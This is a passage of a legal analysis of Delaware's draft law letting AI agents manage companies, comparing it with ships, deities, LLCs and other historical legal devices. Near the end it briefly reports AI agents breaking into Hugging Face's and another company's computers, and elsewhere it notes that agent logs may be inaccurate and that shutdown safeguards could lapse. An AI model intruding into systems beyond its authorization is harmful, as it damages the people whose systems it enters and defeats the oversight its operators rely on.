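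That makes the draft look more like an employer's liability for its employees, except that it would hold the developer liable rather than the operator. The operator is closer to an employer, which is usually the firm that puts the worker on the job. An employer can retrain or dismiss a careless driver, but a grocery firm that rents a model usually cannot correct it, and switching to another supplier does not fix the model for the firms that keep using it.

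## Delaware's draft law for companies run by an AI agent

An AI agent can already run a business in practice. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Legally, Luna is only software that the shop's owner uses. Officials in Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, have drafted a law that would make an agent like Luna a company's official manager and usually protect the owner from the company's debts. Some scholars think existing law already allows more, including a company with no human in charge.

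### Companies without members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how to set up a company run by a computer program, using an American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC protects its owners, called members, from its debts much as a corporation protects its shareholders, but lets them write most of their own rules in an operating agreement. Suppose a programmer forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever her trading program decides and carries on even if it has no members. Then she resigns. Nobody owns the company, but it still has a bank account and can make the contracts the program chooses.

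The weak point is a rule in the model statute, which many states have copied, that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that members cannot change. A judge could answer that an agreement needs parties, and that the 90 days are meant only to give a company time to find a new member.

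Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in 2018 and found it alarming. He expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime and terrorism, because prison does not deter a program. He thought governments would struggle to stop these companies, because governments often do not know who controls the companies they register and a company can move to wherever the rules are loosest. Criminals can already hide behind shell companies run by hired humans, so a program may add less to the danger than he feared. His point about governments competing through looser rules has held up better. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" (Brakel, *Should AIs be people too?*, 2026).

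John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Science* in 2023. According to Nay's later summary, they argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company alone. An article on Technical.ly makes the hopeful case that courts could order an AI-run LLC to pay damages like any other, and that its business partners would normally insist that it carry insurance.

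The absence of a clear ban is weaker than permission, since a judge could still rule against it. The insurance argument also fails for a cyclist hit by a van, because she could not check the van's policy beforehand. If a company with no money and no humans ignores a court order, the judge has nobody to fine or jail.

### One member and one manager

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). It would let businesses try out AICs for 30 months in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules.

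An AIC would have one member. The AIC chapter allows the member to be a human being or a Delaware business, but only businesses could apply during the trial. The member would choose an AI agent to run the company as its manager. The AIC would own its property, owe its debts and be able to sue and be sued. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. A reporter for Spotlight Delaware asked the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", though he did not think anyone would do it.

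The draft rules out Bayern's memberless company, because an AIC dissolves when it has no members. A human's membership ends at death, so the draft would not help with Leibo and colleagues' hard case, an agent that goes on earning for years after its owner dies. Someone would have to wind up the company and pay its creditors.

LoPucki worried that officials would not know which companies were run by software. An AIC would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for in its name, and its public certificate would have to name the member and state that an AI agent manages the business. An ordinary Delaware LLC does not have to name its members on its certificate, so an AIC would be easier to trace to its owner.

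The arrangement looks a little like a Hindu deity's estate, in which one party owns the property and another manages it. But the shebait who manages a deity's land also sues on the deity's behalf, whereas the agent manages the AIC and only the member can start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. Press accounts of agents filing lawsuits therefore describe something the draft doesn't allow. Another difference is that an AIC's profits can go to its member, while a temple's rents are not supposed to enrich the shebait.

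The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name. If the member sold the company's warehouse to a friend for a tenth of its value, it would have to sue itself. Indian judges had to fill the same gap for deities, and in Kanpur a worshipper could sue for the deity's house after the manager had sold it. The draft gives creditors no similar general right, although a court could appoint a receiver to wind up the company, and the receiver might pursue the claim.

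The operating agreement binds the agent, but only the company and the member can enforce it. The draft counts the agent as a "person" only where the draft refers to the manager. In terms of Kurki's bundle, the agent would have duties and practically no rights, like an American ship, while the company it runs would have nearly everything a corporation has.

### How much the member could lose

The member must start the AIC with enough cash to make it "adequately capitalized" and must add more whenever needed to keep it so. The company must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of business. It must hold at least the minimum cash the Secretary of State sets, and its assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum. The draft gives no figure for the minimum. It lets the company buy insurance to protect the member but does not require insurance for victims.

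These rules improve on the Roman peculium, which a master could take back at any time. An AIC cannot pay its member if the payment would leave it short of capital, and a member who knowingly accepts such a payment must return the excess.

Creditors can enforce the member's duty to add money, which could matter more than anything else in the draft. Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $100,000, and the grocery firm puts its $80,000 van and $120,000 account into an AIC, which is then adequately capitalized. After the fatal accident, the AIC owes the cyclist's family $5 million, so it needs assets of more than $5.1 million but has $200,000. Read literally, the draft obliges the firm to put in the missing $4.9 million, and the family, as a creditor, could enforce that duty and recover the full $5 million.

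But the draft also makes an AIC's debts "solely" its own. A judge might conclude that the duty to add money covers only the ordinary needs of the business, because otherwise the member's protection would disappear whenever it was needed. The family would then get $200,000, or 4%. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this protection is the reason to join the trial, so the drafters probably did not intend a literal reading of the duty. Jenkins, in *Delaware Contemplates an "Artificial Intelligence Company"* (2026), reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts whether the AIC would protect owners as intended. Jenkins himself objects that nobody should want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

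The draft also limits veil piercing. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred, a court cannot make the member pay just because the AIC was its tool or its agent. If it wasn't, the claimant can make that argument but still has to persuade the court. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), by Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, describes this more simply, treating a failure to fund the company as an exception to the member's protection. The rule resembles what Judge Fuld wanted in the New York taxi case, a minimum that government sets in advance. Its value to victims depends on the size of that minimum, which nobody has announced. The AIC chapter also doesn't limit how many companies one member can own, so a firm could split its vans among them, as Zucca fears.

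Even if the AIC has enough capital, the member has to pay if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law. The draft defines willful to include cases where the violator should have known the conduct was illegal, which is closer to carelessness than to the word's usual meaning. The member also has to pay if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. Early English and American companies also had to keep to the purposes in their charters, but the usual question then was whether the company's act was valid, whereas under the draft the owner can lose its protection from liability. A grocery firm whose AIC started trading cryptocurrency would have a strong reason to stop it quickly.

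A member probably stays protected if its agent commits fraud without the member's knowledge. This resembles the federal innocent-owner defence in forfeiture cases, and both are weak against owners who ask no questions. The words "should have known" address this weakness only in the cases they cover.

The cyclist's family could still sue the firm for carelessly choosing or supervising the agent, because the draft leaves members liable for their own conduct. The draft also does not protect the company that made the van's software. But the family would lose the argument that the agent's driving counts as the firm's own, as an employee's would.

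### What the agent knows and intends

An AIC has no human managers whose state of mind a court could attribute to it. The draft therefore presumes that the company and its agent know any fact the agent holds, or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended each of its acts and any consequences an ordinarily careful human would have foreseen.

Suppose an AIC that maintains lifts bills a hospital for inspections it never did. Its records show no inspections, so the court would presume the AIC knew the invoice was false and intended the hospital to pay it. A prosecutor would not have to find a dishonest clerk or a guilty senior manager. The presumption would also make cases like *Quoine v B2C2* easier to decide. An agent that can see the market price can work out that someone paying 250 times that price has made a mistake, regardless of what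 its programmer was thinking years earlier.

The closest older rule is the American one that treats an employee's knowledge and intent as the company's, but it still requires proof of what some employee knew or intended. The draft's presumption of knowledge goes much further, because a model trained on millions of documents can derive an enormous number of facts. If an agent orders a drug that reacts badly with another, and one article in its training data mentioned the danger, the company would be presumed to have known about it. Courts do not presume that a hospital knows everything in its library. An AIC could try to rebut the presumption, but the draft does not explain how, and testing what a model knew on a given day would be difficult.

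The presumption of intent could also hurt victims. A careful person would foresee that running a red light may cause a crash, so an agent that runs one is presumed to have intended the crash. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm the insured intended, so an insurer might refuse to pay for the accidents that the family most needs it to cover, unless lawmakers changed the wording or required a policy without that exclusion.

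The agent must also document every action it takes in a signed log. Businesses in the trial must keep their records, including everything the agent receives and produces, for at least two years after their participation ends. In the Dakor case, the people who sued wanted someone other than the temple's servants to account for the offerings, but the draft has the agent report on its own actions. The agent's log may be inaccurate, but an expert could check it against the full record of inputs and outputs. Victims of other AI systems can't count on having such a record.

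The company also makes it easier to know whom to sue when an agent runs as many copies. If forty copies handle a hospital's medicine orders and one makes a mistake that harms a patient, the family can sue the AIC without finding out which copy was responsible. Arbel's *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. On this theory, the company would own the computing power that its AI systems need, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. The group would then respond to lawsuits much as a single sensible person does. That incentive would be weak in Delaware's version, because the member can replace the agent or take out spare profits at any time.

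### Turning it off

Every applicant for the trial would have to swear that it has the technical means to shut its agent down, and explain how it would stop unauthorised activity in an emergency. The Secretary of State or her delegate, who would run the trial, could immediately suspend a business and order its AIC dissolved if there were reasonable grounds to think it was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

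A creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC for cause. Causes include too little capital, illegal activity, acting outside the stated purpose and going 30 days without an agent. The member would have to run the business itself while looking for a replacement agent.

This power works roughly like arresting a ship, because a firm can copy its agent but not the AIC's registration, its bank account or its owner's protection. But the draft does not stop the firm from running the same agent in an ordinary LLC the next day, under ordinary liability, whereas a ship under arrest cannot sail under another flag.

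The promise that the agent can be shut down appears only in the rules for the trial, not in the chapter that creates the AIC. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she hopes to move the AIC from the trial into permanent law if the trial goes well. Unless legislators then added the requirement to the AIC chapter, it would lapse when the trial ended.

New York's 1811 law on manufacturing companies was also temporary at first and covered only some kinds of business. But New York was making an existing arrangement available without a special charter, whereas Delaware would be testing whether software can manage a company safely, so the results of its trial matter more. Delaware's Act would expire 36 months after becoming law. If officials took the full six months allowed to start the trial, it would end on the day the Act expired. The final report would be due six months later, so legislators might have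 to decide whether to extend the Act before seeing the report.

### Whether Delaware needs it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not lawmakers approve. They expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States gives the agents no legal way to operate. An AIC gives victims a known defendant with money, and it gives business partners a warning that they are dealing with a test. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez compare the AIC to the modern corporation, which was also controversial when it was new.

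Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to trading platforms. He also said that nobody is clearly accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. That second claim is doubtful for contracts, because under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act a firm already owes the money due under contracts made by a program it uses. A firm that moved its agent into an AIC would usually owe less.

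His complaint is stronger when the agent's owner is anonymous or abroad, but such an owner is unlikely to join Delaware's trial program. Applicants will tend to be businesses that courts could already find. They would get protection from liability in return for accepting supervision, keeping records and holding some capital. Whether this exchange is good for the public depends mostly on how much capital the Secretary requires.

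Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because so many companies form there (*Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*). Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, objected that the state has no overall plan to deal with the damage such companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the owner's protection too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

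Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. The draft does define who is liable, but for most debts that is the AIC, so Hoffman's worry remains unless the AIC has enough money to pay them.

During the trial, an AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, a term that excludes human beings. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell to a restaurant but not to a diner. Its customers would be businesses that had received a written warning and, like the leather merchants who supplied Aron Salomon's company, could refuse to deal. Bystanders, who get no warning, would be the most exposed. The draft gives them no priority over other creditors if the AIC fails, whereas admiralty courts rank collision victims ahead of suppliers. The only debt the draft expressly ranks first is the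 state's $1,000 annual tax.

### Closed records and a private partner

Records that applicants give the state would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. Officials could share them with other regulators and grand juries, and would have to publish a final report. An injured outsider could still demand the agent's logs in a lawsuit, but journalists and other potential victims could not use the records law to find out how many AICs had run short of money or behaved dangerously. Applicants have a fair claim to keep trade secrets, but that would justify withholding only parts of a file.

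The state is developing the framework in a partnership led by Norm Ai, Nay's company, which turns laws and regulations into AI systems. Companies run by agents might well need such a product. Delaware's Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it pays Norm Ai or what agreements the two have.

As Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez would set the minimum capital, run the trial, chair the committee that approves applicants and appoint two of its ten voting members. A business suspended by the administrator could appeal only to that committee, not to a court. The Secretary also has a financial reason to want the trial to succeed. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and she told the June meeting that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to it. LoPucki predicted that states would compete for this money, but he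 expected them to neglect the problem, not design a company for AI agents.

On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The committee's news release, which Targeted News Service carried, announced an investigation into potential harm and a "lack of transparency".

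### The rights monster

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They use Delaware's proposal as an example. In his summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel argues that companies have gained many of the rights that people have over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and that an AI system running a company would inherit all of them. He adds that AI systems are easier than companies to mistake for people and can argue for more rights themselves.

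The company would hold the rights under this draft, so "inherit" is too strong. The agent could not sue to enforce them or stop the member from replacing it. American judges have mostly derived companies' rights from the people behind them, so an AIC's claim to free speech would probably rest on its member's right to free speech. But Hoel is right that whoever runs a company exercises its rights in practice. If the member did not pay attention, an agent could spend the company's money on political advertisements, and the law would treat the spending as the company's speech.

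The slide itself is harder to judge. An AIC's member would have the same reason to seek rights for the company as the shareholders who won them for corporations. The first constitutional claim might well challenge the draft's own safeguards. If the Secretary dissolved a profitable AIC, the member could argue that the state had taken its property without a fair hearing. A court could accept that claim without giving the agent any rights, but the agent would then be harder to turn off. Idaho or Utah judges might also have to decide whether recognising a Delaware AIC would break their own state's ban on AI personhood.

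Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, and that the law require registration and decisions that humans can read in court, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability. The draft would meet part of this with registration numbers and signed records, but it does not require the agent to write those records in terms a judge could follow. It also does not require a human to approve anything the agent does, because the trial is meant to test a company without routine human supervision.

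### Where the bill stands

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the draft as of late November 2026, and the copy dated 2 June names no sponsor. Legislators expect to consider it after they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Meyer, who answered "On it!" in April when the investor Mark Cuban called for a state to let people form companies with AI agents, has a political stake in it. In late October his office was still reviewing Comer's letter. If legislators passed the draft unchanged in June 2027, the trial would start by December 2027 and end by June 2030.

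## How long legal change took and what set it off

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who are promoting Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents (AICs), say that the ordinary corporation, the public benefit corporation and the series LLC all met opposition at first and then spread. If that is the usual pattern, legislators can expect today's objections to fade. Checking the claim requires knowing when the earlier changes happened, who wanted them and who resisted them.

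Each duration in the table runs from the first date in its row to the last. The older rows end when a legislature or top court set a rule that later lawyers mostly took for granted.

| Subject | New activity or harm | First legal response | Settled rule | Years | Who decided | Who pushed; who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway deaths, England | Steam railways from 1830 | 1833: £2 deodand on a wagon | 1846: deodands end, families can sue | 16 | Parliament | Campbell and angry juries; railway companies |
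| Ships, United States | Debts and collisions of ships with distant owners | 1824: Supreme Court opinion on liens for repairs | 1868: ship pays for the fault of a compulsory pilot | 44 | Judges | Suppliers and collision victims; shipowners |
| Ships, England | The same | 1851: lien follows a ship to an innocent buyer | 1998: the lawsuit is against the owners | 147 | Judges | Shipowners; cargo claimants |
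| Companies, Britain | Large businesses without charters | 1844: incorporation by registration | 1897: company is separate even from its main owner | 53 | Parliament, then judges | Investors; unpaid suppliers |
| Hindu deities, India | Managers who treated temple property as their own | 1875: manager has only a guardian's powers | 1925: idol can sue and may need its own representative | 50 | Judges | Worshippers; temple servants and managers |
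| LLC, United States | Investors who wanted limited liability without company tax | 1977: Wyoming's law | 1996: every state has a law | 19 | State legislatures and tax officials | Business lawyers; tax officials |
| Benefit corporation, United States | Businesses with social aims as well as profits | 2010: Maryland's law | Most states have a version | 16 so far | State legislatures | Founders and campaigners; some company lawyers |
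| AI systems | Software that acts without step-by-step direction | 2017: European Parliament suggests "electronic persons" | None | 9 so far | Mostly legislatures | Some businesses and scholars; other scholars and many legislators |

The 1875 entry is a Privy Council decision.

### What moved judges and legislators

Railway deaths led juries to raise their deodands from £2 to £2,000 within eight years, but judges cancelled nearly all the large ones. Parliament changed the law only once Campbell's package offered both sides something, giving families a right to sue and freeing the companies from a penalty that did not depend on fault.

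Judges made the rules on American ships and Indian deities without waiting for a legislature, because litigants had brought them disputes they had to decide. The process was slow, since a court can rule only on the cases that reach it. Courts in different places also reached different answers. English and American judges dealt with the same Atlantic trade, and sometimes the same ships, but the Americans treated the ship as the wrongdoer while the English looked for a liable owner. Courts in Idaho and Delaware could diverge over AI in the same way.

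A statute can also leave its most important question open for decades. Parliament allowed limited liability in 1855, but the House of Lords did not decide until 1897 whether one man could use it to avoid paying his own firm's suppliers. Delaware's draft would similarly leave judges to decide whether an AIC's owner must put in more money to pay accident victims.

### How the LLC spread

The LLC is the best documented of the faster cases. Hamill's *The Story of LLCs* traces it to Hamilton Brothers, a Denver oil exploration company. Its investors wanted to use early drilling losses to reduce their own taxes, as partners could, while also having a shareholder's protection from debts. The company had been using Panamanian businesses that offered both. In the mid-1970s an adviser, Frank Burke, drafted an American version.

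Burke's group tried Alaska first. In her earlier article, *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company* (1998), Hamill cites a letter reporting that the state's Senate passed the bill by 14 votes to 4 in 1976, but it died in a House committee. Bishop, in *Through the looking glass*, attributes Alaska's rejection of the idea in 1975 to doubts about its tax treatment. Hamill blames unrelated politics, but she relies on letters from the bill's supporters, who had reason to play down those doubts. Wyoming passed an identical bill in 1977 without a struggle.

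The main obstacle was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. It taxed an unincorporated business as a partnership if it lacked at least two of four corporate features: freely transferable shares, a life that outlasted its members, central management and limited liability. Wyoming's LLC lacked the first two, so it should have qualified, but the IRS took more than three years to confirm this in a private ruling. Meanwhile, the IRS proposed to tax every business with limited liability as a corporation, then withdrew the proposal in 1983 after heavy criticism. In the LLC's first decade, only Florida copied Wyoming, and fewer than 100 businesses used the new form.

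On 2 September 1988 the IRS ruled publicly that a Wyoming LLC counted as a partnership. At the top tax rates of the time, 34% for companies and 28% for individuals, a corporation with a $1 million profit would pay $340,000, and its owners would pay another $184,800 when it distributed the rest, leaving them $475,200. The owners of an LLC with the same profit would pay tax once and keep $720,000.

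Eighteen states had LLC laws by the end of 1992 and 36 by the end of 1993. Alaska, which could have been first, was still considering one when 34 states already allowed LLCs, according to an Alaska Legislature file. The last three states passed theirs in 1996, and by 2001 more than 800,000 LLCs were filing tax returns. Two lawyers, Barbara Spudis and Bob Keatinge, led the campaign for these laws. One group of volunteers held a conference call every Saturday morning for two years to write a model law.

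Hamill worked in the IRS's legal office from 1990 to 1994 and saw much of this herself. She attributes the LLC's success to the campaigners' persistence and the absence of organised opposition. The only resistance came from the IRS, which had a question about one rule, and it ended once the IRS had answered that question. People whom LLCs would later injure took no part in the debate because they had no reason yet to object.

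### Testing the sponsors' claim

The modern corporation fits the claim better, but the change took much longer. New York passed its general incorporation law for manufacturers in 1811, and it was 1875 before almost every state let businesses incorporate without a special charter. Legislatures still issued almost 20,000 special charters over the following century, by Hamill's count.

The public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Maryland passed the first law of this kind in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. Delaware at first required 90% of shareholders to approve a switch to the new form. It cut this to two-thirds in 2015 and dropped the special requirement in 2020. Critics argued that the form was unnecessary or let managers avoid answering to shareholders, so the dispute was mostly about relations inside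 the company. The OpenAI company that California is suing is a public benefit corporation.

The series LLC supports the claim least. It is a single LLC divided into compartments, each with its own assets and debts. Delaware introduced it in 1996, and only around twenty states had followed by the early 2020s, whereas all fifty had adopted the ordinary LLC. A grocery firm could use it to put each of its fifty delivery vans in a separate compartment. Zucca worries about this kind of splitting with AI entities.

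A list of successful legal forms leaves out the ones that failed. Some states offered limited liability through "partnership associations" long before the LLC, but few businesses used them because the laws capped the number of partners and required the main office to be in the state.

Critics of the AIC have organised before the first one exists, which was not true of the LLC. Four states have legislated against AI personhood, and a congressional committee is investigating Delaware's plan. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute promoted a declaration of 33 principles, one of which is that AI should have no legal personhood. The institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters wanted human oversight of AI and accountability for AI companies. The poll is weak evidence about AICs, because those principles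 are easy to support and the institute was campaigning for them.

### AI on the same clock

By 2026, nine years had passed since the European Parliament suggested "electronic persons". England's railways reached the same stage in 1839, before any of the large deodands. British companies reached it in 1853, two years before Parliament offered them limited liability. The LLC reached it in 1986, when two states had LLC laws and hardly anyone used them. An observer in any of those years would have had trouble predicting the outcome.

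Legislators have moved in two directions since 2017. Idaho's ban took effect in July 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot boom cannot have caused it. Delaware's legislators introduced a resolution on AI agents on 25 June 2025, and the governor signed it on 23 July, according to BillTrack50's *DE HJR7* (2025). Three Democrats and two Republicans sponsored it. The legislators asked the state's AI commission to report by 2 January 2026, and the draft law that followed is dated 2 June.

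Delaware passed its AI sandbox resolution without an accident prompting it. In Delaware News' *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025), officials talk about attracting AI companies, and one senator wants to put Delaware ahead of other states. This resembles the competition for corporations at the end of the nineteenth century, when New Jersey loosened its company law to suit the managers of big businesses and other states copied it to win the filing fees. Delaware won that competition and became the favourite home of corporations.

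Accidents have instead pushed lawmakers toward stricter liability for developers. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued the company, and members of Congress have since drafted rules that would make developers pay for harm their models cause. Railway deaths similarly led Parliament to let victims' families sue the railway company. Competition for business could therefore produce AICs in a few states while anger about accidents produces stricter liability for developers everywhere.

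### Four reversals

Parliament abolished the deodand after six centuries. Judges had already made it nearly useless against railways, and a new right to sue gave bereaved families a better remedy.

The English rejection of the personification of ships also came after claimants had gained another way to recover money. By the time of the *Indian Grace* decision, claimants could often arrest another of the owner's ships, so treating the ship itself as the wrongdoer no longer helped them much.

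The Ganges ruling appointed guardians for the river but provided no money. India's Supreme Court suspended it after about four months and put nothing in its place.

The European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" in 2017 and changed its mind in 2020, less than four years later. According to *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, after the open letter against the idea, an expert group appointed by the European Commission offered another way to compensate victims. It recommended that operators of high-risk systems pay without proof of fault, that manufacturers pay for defects, and that insurance be compulsory for the riskiest systems. Operators that had not kept the required logs would bear the burden of proof. With this alternative, lawmakers no longer needed an electronic person to fill a gap in liability.

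In three of the four cases, people gave up the older or stranger legal device when they had a better way to get compensation. This suggests there will be less interest in AI personhood where legislators require insurance or make developers pay, and more where victims have nobody to sue.

### Whether enthusiasm for AI drives the debate

Novelli and colleagues argue that the scholarly debate changes with the technology's successes and setbacks. In optimistic periods, writers consider giving AI systems a broad set of rights and duties, like those of a human being or a company. In sceptical periods, they ask about single rights, such as protection from mistreatment. In the early 1980s, lawyers mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether a computer could be an author. When machine learning improved in the 2000s, more of them considered whether AI systems could make contracts, pay taxes or commit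 crimes, and many were sympathetic.

The period since 2017 fits the argument less well. Publications on AI personhood increased, citations of Solum's 1992 essay roughly doubled, and AI attracted huge investment, yet Novelli and colleagues find that scholars became more pessimistic about broad personhood. They attribute this partly to criticism of concrete proposals like the European one, so legal personhood for AI may be easier to favour before anyone has drafted the law.

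Harris also found that academic publications on moral concern for AI had grown exponentially. He suggests causes including influential publications, the spread of the technology and news events. Both studies measure what academics write, which is a poor guide to when legislatures act. The Idaho proposal grew out of worries about orangutans and trees as much as about computers.

Novelli and colleagues doubt that American judges will recognise AI systems as persons on their own. They rely on a study of US decisions about the status of artificial entities, which found that the most common reason for treating something as a person was that a statute did so, at 45%. The ability to sue came next, at 15%, although that reasoning is circular, since an entity can usually sue because it is already a person. They add that AI systems might first have to act as persons in practice for a long time, as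 companies did. Ships and deities are evidence against this view, because judges recognised both without a statute. But those judges had little legislation to work with, whereas statutes in Idaho and Utah now forbid judges from recognising AI systems as persons.

In November 2025, Alexander and colleagues saw a consensus forming that company-style personhood does not suit AI, and that any good reason to recognise AI systems would be a reason to treat them more like human beings. By June 2026, Delaware had drafted a law modelled on the company, and Argentina's president had proposed "non-human corporations". Ehrett criticises AI personhood but expects AI to gain some form of political recognition eventually.

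### What law professors and the public think

In *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, Martínez and Tobia (2023) asked American law professors which groups include at least some "persons" whose rights, interests or well-being the law should protect. Only 6.5% accepted or leaned towards including "artificially intelligent beings", and 85.7% were against it. The survey had 512 respondents to its legal theory questions and a response rate of about 17%.

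This result is harder to interpret because only 40.3% of the professors counted corporations as persons, though American law has done so for two centuries. Many apparently considered who deserves protection rather than who can own property and go to court, so their answers are better evidence about human-like status for AI than about a device such as the AIC.

The public is more open to the idea, at least in theory. For *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults to assume that some AI systems could feel pleasure and pain. Of the respondents, 33.4% agreed that at least some such systems are persons, and 34.9% thought such systems should be able to sue in at least some cases. Both figures were the lowest for any of the nine groups in the survey. For personhood, the figure was 54.0% for corporations and 48.1% for animals. Martínez and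 Winter also cite a survey of 500 law professors in English-speaking countries, in which just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for letting a sentient AI sue.

Martínez and Winter recruited their participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questions, asked in late 2024, from 1,510 people on Prolific and 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample. The answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. The Prolific group was less concerned about the welfare of AI systems and less afraid of them. Since these differences could push opinions on legal personhood in opposite directions, the 33.4% could be too high or too low.

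In the nationally representative samples, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. That is a quick shift for public opinion, but it does not clearly show opposition to rights for AI, because people might support the ban out of fear of sentient machines or because they think it would be cruel to create and then own them.

### Why the dates are a weak guide

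Seven earlier cases are too few for a reliable average. They are also a skewed sample, because lawyers remember the cases that changed the law and rarely write about legal devices that courts quickly rejected.

How long each change took also depends on the starting date. Companies took 53 years to reach *Salomon* if the count begins in 1844, but 177 if it begins in 1720, when Parliament banned unchartered firms from selling shares. For Hindu deities, the count could begin with medieval inscriptions that describe gods as owners of land. For AI, it could begin in 1999, before modern agents existed, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act settled that a firm owes the money on contracts its program makes.

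AI is also changing faster than the earlier technologies did. Locomotives were bigger and faster in 1846 than in 1830, but they could still kill people in much the same ways, so a rule written for the older ones still suited the newer ones. In 2017 the best-known candidate for robot rights was Sophia. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into another company's computers. Delaware's trial would last 30 months, and by the end the agents running companies might have changed so much that the early results would be out of date.
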